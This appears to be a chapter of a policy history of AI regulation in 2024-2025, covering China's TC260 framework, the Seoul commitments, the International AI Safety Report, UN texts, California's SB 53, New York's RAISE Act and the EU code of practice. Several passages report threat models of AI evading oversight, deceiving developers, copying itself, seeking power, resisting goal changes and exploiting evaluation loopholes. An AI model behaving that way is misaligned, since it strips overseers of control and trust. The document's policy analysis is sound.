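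The law firm Cooley, in *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, expected ministers to publish an update on new duties for developers by the end of 2024. Before they did, Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the general election on 4 July. The King's Speech on 17 July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Labour did not repeat the Conservatives' long list of conditions, but it did not specify which dangers the law would address, and its list of planned bills included none on AI. Ministers had not published a draft by the end of the year, so the companies' obligations in Britain were the same as under Sunak.

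### China's party resolution

A day after the King's Speech, the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party finished its third plenum, where the party has traditionally announced major economic reforms. The committee's *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024) contains about 300 reforms to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. One would create a system for overseeing AI safety.

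The commitment is a single clause, and the party did not explain which dangers it meant. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translated it as an "AI security supervision system". "Safety" is also a fair translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. Such a system could guard against uncontrollable machines, or against foreign hackers and forbidden political content.

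A party resolution does not bind AI companies directly, as a law would, but it carries far more weight than a British or American party's manifesto because the party directs the state. The day after the plenum, leaders of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, met to study the resolution. *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (NPC Observer, 2024) reports that they called it a "programmatic document" and told the legislature's staff to carry out the tasks it set. The clause on AI therefore made new rules likely but did not settle what they would contain.

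### The AI Safety Governance Framework

On 9 September, the standards committee TC260 released the more detailed *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260 writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. The framework lists more than two dozen risks, from biased training data to terrorism, and matches each with countermeasures.

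One entry, on AI becoming uncontrollable, warns that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. Apart from self-awareness, this is close to the argument from instrumental convergence. TC260's English version states that "there is a risk" of all this. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translated the Chinese more cautiously, as a possibility that "is not ruled out". The difference matters to anyone quoting the Framework as proof that Beijing expects a takeover.

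TC260 filed the entry under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. The only technical countermeasure it listed for this risk was efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Those controls might help a power company shut down a faulty system, but they would do little about a model that had already copied itself onto computers elsewhere. The experts gave more practical advice about weapons. They said developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of their training sets, and people should be able to trace how customers use a system.

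TC260 also proposed that the state register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a threshold, and require safeguards throughout their life cycle. This resembles the EU's approach, but the Framework is guidance, with no numerical threshold or penalties. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the Framework's successor to the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster.

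In January 2025, four months after releasing the Framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Over the following months officials put into effect some of these standards, which covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer regard control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and labelling fits that priority better than it fits fear of a takeover by AI. TC260 returned to the subject of a takeover in a second version of the Framework in September 2025, which suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that this version had brought existential risks into policy considerations, which suggests that the 2024 passage had not yet done so.

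### South Korea, Australia, Canada and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. Most of the Act promotes the industry or regulates "high-impact" uses, such as in health care. But like the EU, legislators also imposed duties based on the computation used to train a system. Above a threshold to be set by presidential decree, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A company that defied an order to correct a violation could be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The Act also gives the science ministry a legal basis to question developers, which is more important than the fine.

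Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" in September 2024, including testing, record-keeping and meaningful human oversight. They would apply to high-risk uses and to general-purpose models, whose dangers are harder to foresee because they have so many uses. The government put the proposal out for consultation and had not introduced a bill by the end of the year.

Canada had proposed its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill. The act defined harm as physical, psychological or economic injury to an individual, or damage to an individual's property. Extinction would technically qualify, but the definition was an unlikely starting point for a law meant to prevent it. The bill spent 2024 in a parliamentary committee and lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was suspended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. In November 2024 the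 government opened an AI safety institute with C$50 million over five years.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 without passing an AI law, and in September the institute published guidance on evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. Japan's 2025 law relied on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Neither the Canadian institute nor the Japanese one could order a developer to hand over a model or delay its release.

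## Agreements between states in 2024

In 2024, governments negotiated summit declarations, two United Nations resolutions, a digital compact and a statement on nuclear weapons, none of them legally binding. The year's one AI treaty, from the Council of Europe, would bind only countries that ratified it, and none had done so by the end of December. Ministers from 27 countries came closest to addressing the concerns behind the extinction warnings in May, when they recognised that AI systems might evade human oversight.

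### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and Britain chaired the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders, ministers and companies each agreed to a separate text.

The leaders' text, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), is the vaguest of these agreements. Ten countries and the European Union signed it: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and supported the creation of more AI safety institutes. All ten countries had accepted the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at Bletchley six months earlier, but in Seoul their leaders mentioned neither catastrophe nor losing control of AI.

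The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the much more detailed *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. Its list of countries omits China, Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, and adds Mexico and New Zealand. The ministers wrote that frontier models could pose "severe risks", and gave two examples. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

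The second example is more precise about how people might lose control of AI than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments had referred only to "issues of control". The ministers distinguished between what a model can do and what it tends to do, and they used the word "misalignment". But they were less precise than the declaration about how bad the result might be, since they did not define "severe" and dropped "catastrophic".

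They also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe without adequate precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK Government announced in a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording was weaker. It described a "plan to collaborate" and an "ambition", which did not commit any country to act.

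### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies made the third set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. China's government did not join the ministerial statement, but a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, made the company commitments. The commitments are voluntary, according to the copy in AGORA, and no government gained the power to enforce them.

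Each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier examples, decides that a model would be intolerable if it let untrained people do the work of weapons specialists. Alder tests each new model for this ability and, if it finds it, adds safeguards until the remaining risk falls below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, Alder has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

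That last promise was stronger than anything governments had promised one another. However, each company would choose its own thresholds, run its own tests and judge the results. The text recommended that companies take advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". It also allowed them to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

### What became of the thresholds

Governments did not publish shared thresholds before the French summit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described the work on intolerable-risk thresholds as an "emerging area". It traced this work to Seoul and compared its premise to that of the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as unacceptable however well people manage them. Those bans are treaties between states, whereas the work on AI thresholds had been left mainly to companies.

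Most of the leading developers published frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts four companies that joined the original sixteen signatories and twelve that have published frameworks. Ten of the twelve on its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, are original signatories. The six original signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

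The frameworks commit the companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Plans for preventing loss of control were especially thin, and often only described research the company hoped to do. Aviation is a harsh comparison for a young industry, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down, although outsiders can hold it only to its written commitments.

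*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) found that companies had set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner". It cites METR's finding that only nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. The thresholds that companies did set were hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI considers what a model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much extra harm it is likely to cause, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

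They propose converting such language into expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from each success. Suppose criminals launch 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $200 million. If a new model doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $400 million to $600 million. Regulators could then set one limit for every company. They would also adjust for how widely a developer releases the model.

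The method depends on data. Anterola and colleagues could produce illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to do the same. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed measuring whether progress had sped up, without estimating the harm. They did not propose a separate threshold for a model that evades human oversight, the second danger that ministers had named in Seoul.

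In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest scorer, removed its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The old policy already had an escape clause for that situation, and Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they welcomed its new public reports on risk. But they worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

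Anthropic's reasoning shows a flaw in the Seoul arrangement. Governments let each company decide when to stop, but only a rule that applied to all of them would remove the pressure to keep going. The frameworks have since gained some legal force. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to have one, but neither measure has made the companies agree on thresholds.

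### The International AI Safety Report

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. It was the interim version of the report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce and Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council about extinction the year before. The report's independent writers had the final say. Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, though several later reviewed the 2026 edition.

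The report defined loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even once it is clear that they are causing harm. It found broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of this because they were not capable enough. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. There was no agreed method for estimating the probability, so the report could not establish which view was right.

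The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI carefully weighed the arguments on both sides. It cited mathematical work on agents that resist shutdown, but questioned how well this work applied to real systems. It also noted that permanent loss of control need not be a catastrophe, giving the example of computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. It mentioned the 2023 extinction statement as a sign of concern among researchers, but added that opinions could not replace research. One panellist, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, still recorded a concern that the report's tone was "excessively negative" and might make the future seem bleak whatever governments did.

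The next two editions left the disagreement in place but changed what surrounded it.

| Edition | Worst outcome named in the key points on loss of control | Findings about AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | None specified | Too limited to pose a significant risk |
| January 2025 | "Marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | "Modest" progress toward abilities that could undermine control |
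| February 2026 | The same | Early signs of those abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control |

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave extinction a more prominent place. Both this edition and the next attributed the possibility to "some experts" without endorsing it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had become better at planning and, in tests, more successful at undermining oversight. They also found that models often exploited loopholes in their evaluations, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety.

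Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Governments can address the third condition by limiting what AI systems may operate in power grids or banks, even while the other two remain in dispute.

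The 2026 edition found that agents still failed at long tasks, but that the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It covered evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the much more capable agents of 2026. Its list of countries and organisations that nominated panellists includes China but not the United States.

### The United Nations

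Many of the UN's 193 members have no frontier developers, and they were generally more worried about missing AI's benefits than about losing control of it. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. The Assembly urged countries to stop using AI systems that they could not operate in line with human rights law. It also noted that badly designed or misused systems could increase the risk of accidents. The resolution did not mention extinction or existential risk, and it did not cover military AI.

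China led a second resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July with American support. It called on richer countries to help poorer ones acquire skills, computing power and other resources for AI, and it called for business conditions that did not discriminate between countries. Like the first, it covered only civilian AI and did not mention existential risk. The two rivals could support each other's resolutions partly because neither had to accept any limit on its own developers. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

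The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a group of 39 experts, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members wrote that they had consulted people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared unemployment or even extinction, and that they did not know which future was more likely. They recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a fund to help poorer countries, and a small AI office within the UN.

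The experts did not recommend an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, although António Guterres had supported that idea in 2023. They thought states might need one if the risks became more serious. However, states would probably need years to negotiate and staff such an agency, and the experts recognised that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear.

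World leaders accepted two of these proposals on 22 September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. They committed to creating the scientific panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, and a global dialogue on AI governance. They did not mention existential risk from AI in the compact. Near the start of the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the compact is attached, they warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but did not name AI as one of them. Quoting the pact as UN recognition that AI could end humanity therefore combines this general warning with a separate passage on AI. Both agreements are political commitments.

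### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Israel were among the first to sign. To enter into force, it needed five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members.

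Countries that ratify must make sure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have ways to assess and reduce risks, and must consider whether to ban or suspend uses incompatible with those values. The drafters were thinking about harms such as discrimination and interference with elections, and did not mention extinction or loss of control.

The convention's exemptions matter more than the omission. It does not cover national defence, lets countries exclude activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It might therefore not apply to a military system or an unreleased frontier model, both of which worry people who warn about loss of control. Countries can also choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The convention was legally the strongest international text of 2024, but it had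 little bearing on the danger that the ministers in Seoul had described.

### Nuclear weapons and the institute network

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's summary, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which they had never done together before. The understanding was spoken, and each government described it in its own summary. There was no treaty, and neither government had a way to check on the other. Biden had already barred American agencies from removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

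The two leaders agreed only that people should not hand this decision to a machine. They did not address whether an AI system might take control that nobody had given it, or mislead the people making the decision. Even so, the two leading AI powers had agreed directly about a way in which AI could contribute to billions of deaths, and neither had to accept a wider theory about superintelligence to do so.

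Four days later, government testers met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that governments had agreed in Seoul to create it. The first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which took the chair. China was not a member. The institutes planned to share methods for testing models and assessing risks, but the network gave them no new power over developers. In their first joint exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, whether it made up answers, and how well it performed in several languages. They wanted to learn how to get consistent results across countries, and postponed the harder problem of testing whether a model would evade human oversight.

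## The American change of course in 2025 and the laws that advanced

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, two months after the United States took the chair of the new testing network. He revoked Biden's executive order that day, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed a second order, the Trump administration's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. Developers no longer had to report very large training runs, which had been their only federal duty related to loss of control.

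The administration spent much of the year opposing AI regulation abroad and in the states. It also continued much of the government's work on dangerous AI, usually describing it as security work. Meanwhile, California, New York and the European Union adopted rules on catastrophic or systemic risks that explicitly covered loss of control.

### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits in Paris in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He conceded that safety concerns would not all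 "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (Mintz, 2025) lists his four priorities as American leadership in AI, light regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and growth that benefits workers.

Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the summit's final statement. It called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, narrower digital divides and attention to AI's energy use, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Unlike the Seoul ministers' statement, it did not describe models that evade human oversight.

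The United States and Britain did not sign, and the Law Gazette noted that their reasons seemed to be opposite. The Americans gave no official explanation, but Vance had just warned against excessive regulation. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Trump. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government might disagree with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal and hoped it would help British firms work with American ones.

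Britain's stated reason is plausible, because the statement was weaker on security than those Britain helped write at Bletchley and Seoul, though declining to sign did not strengthen the text. Neither refusal was a rejection of the extinction warnings, because signing the statement did not require accepting them.

### Two institutes with new names

On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would study the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle said in the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change".

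Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in writing that risks might come not only from people misusing AI models but "from the models themselves", citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. He added that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but must not ignore them (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). He thus used one of the report's findings to justify government policy, but left out its reference to extinction.

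The American institute changed more. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025)). CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but it would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also defend American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

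Governor Newsom had used the phrase "demonstrable risks" when he vetoed SB 1047. The phrase suits dangers that testers can measure today, such as a model's knowledge of virology. It is a poor fit for loss of control of a much more capable future system, because nobody can demonstrate that risk before such a system exists. The U.S. Department of Commerce did tell CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems.

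### What the Action Plan kept

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Most of it was about speeding up growth through fewer regulations, more data centres, and exports of American AI. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

But the plan also acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how to understand and control AI systems and make them resistant to attack. People worried about extinction had wanted such research for years, but the administration wanted it because commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

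CAISI would also test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological, chemical, nuclear and other weapons. Agencies would plan their response to AI failures. Officials would explore using location checks to detect advanced chips that had reached hostile countries. Anyone receiving federal research money would have to get synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screened their orders and customers, and the plan called for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This requirement, the plan's firmest proposal against AI-assisted bioweapons, applied to laboratories and left AI developers' cooperation voluntary.

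Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, praised much of this work. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), he wrote that protecting against weapons of this kind should have support from both parties.

### The case for fewer rules

The administration's first argument for restraint in regulating AI was that a law that slowed American companies would not slow Chinese ones. If China took the lead, it argued, Americans might face dangerous systems without having studied them first. The Action Plan argued that the risks in leading American models would probably soon appear in adversaries' models, so a lead would give the government time to prepare. In Paris, Vance said officials should be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors.

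The growing number of state laws gave the administration another argument. States had passed one law on AI by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). A large company can pay lawyers to help it follow 50 sets of rules, but a start-up may not be able to. Researchers who took the danger of losing control of AI seriously also admitted that the evidence about it was weak, so politicians could easily write the wrong rules and find them hard to repeal.

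These arguments have some force against a badly designed law, but less against rules on loss of control. If an American company cannot control its own model, a lead over China does not help, and pressure to maintain that lead may leave less time for testing. The worry about start-ups hardly applies to California's SB 53, because its main duties fall only on companies with annual revenues above $500 million. The states were also not preoccupied with extinction. Migineishvili and colleagues read all 18 reports published by state AI committees and found that they emphasised benefits over risks, and often discussed the risks only briefly.

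### The attempts to stop state laws

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's main tax bill. Microsoft and Meta made it a top priority, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, feared it would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

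Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried again in November through the annual defence bill. They hoped to stop new rules in New York and California, according to people familiar with the talks (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry*, 2025). By 2 December Scalise had conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

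Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cannot repeal a state law, but it put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to some federal money for broadband.
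- Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to pass or enforce such laws.
- Two regulators would examine whether federal rules could override state ones, and White House advisers would draft a bill to do so.

The order named only one law as a target, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and did not mention catastrophic risk or SB 53. But the bill's drafters had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and government purchasing, but not those on catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department also had to identify laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53, which works mostly through disclosure, was an obvious candidate.

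Despite the threat, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were still pursuing AI bills the following September, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety and SB 1047 as a stricter version. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 to enact the recommendations of the experts Newsom recruited after the veto.

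The statute defines a catastrophic risk in two parts. A developer's model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft had set the first figure at more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

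- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The third item is new, because SB 1047 covered harmful acts by a model that few people were supervising but did not name escape from control as a danger in itself. Legislators also listed "loss of control" among the possible catastrophic risks in the new law's opening findings. The table compares the two texts, using AGORA's copy of the new law.

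| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Companies covered | Any developer of a covered model | Any developer of a covered model, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from some causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
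| Safety plan | Write one, publish an edited version and take reasonable care | Write one, publish it and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Use inside the company | Mostly forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No requirement |
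| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Computing companies | Identify certain customers and be able to stop their work | No requirement |
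| Fines | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 still uses computation to determine which models it covers, although Newsom had objected in 2024 to choosing them by computation and cost. The more important change from SB 1047 is that SB 53 does not let the state forbid a release. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, finds that its new model might help an amateur make a virus. Under SB 1047, Alder could not have released the model while an unreasonable risk remained. Under SB 53, Alder must publish a summary of its findings and follow its own safety plan, but it may release the model if the plan allows that risk. The fine for breaking the plan is at most $1 million, compared with $15 million for a first violation in the earlier example under SB 1047.

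The reporting rules also have a gap. If a model escapes Alder's control and someone is hurt, Alder must report the escape. Otherwise, Alder generally has to report it only if the model deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Alder might not have to report a model that quietly copied itself to another company's servers, although an early warning would be most useful then. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets fines only for the large ones.

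Still, SB 53 is legally enforceable, unlike the Seoul commitments. Large developers must explain how they will manage the risk that a model evades oversight while the company is using it internally, and the attorney general can sue them if they don't follow their own plans. The act also allows California to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, so a national law could replace part of the act without a court battle.

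### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was meant to prevent "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A developer was responsible only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of its activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered a narrower standard than California's.

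Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, the week after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and brought the bill's definitions close to those in SB 53, including the figure of 50 people and the reference to a model evading control. New York kept a few stricter provisions. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, violations after the first can cost up to $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The law takes effect in January 2027.

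The governors of both states accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe, possibly because people lost control of a model, but they would not let the state block a model for that reason.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter on safety and security.

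The chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act. It lists four risks that a company must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to having its goals changed, and AI that improves other AI. The definition and these causes cover most of the argument behind the extinction warnings, although the definition does not specify how many people might be harmed.

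If Alder signs the code, it must assess the risk of losing control of its model even if its managers think the idea far-fetched. It must gather evidence, test the model, describe how harm might occur, and estimate its likelihood and severity. Alder then compares the result with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or withhold the model. It must also send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office before release and, in most cases, let outside experts test the model.

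The code is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and companies that refuse must persuade the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

In the EU, as in California, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU's rules are stronger because the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to challenge a weak assessment and ultimately restrict a model.

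### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On the day that Newsom signed SB 53, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which was much closer to the bill Newsom had vetoed. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to a testing programme at the Energy Department, and could not release them without taking part. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

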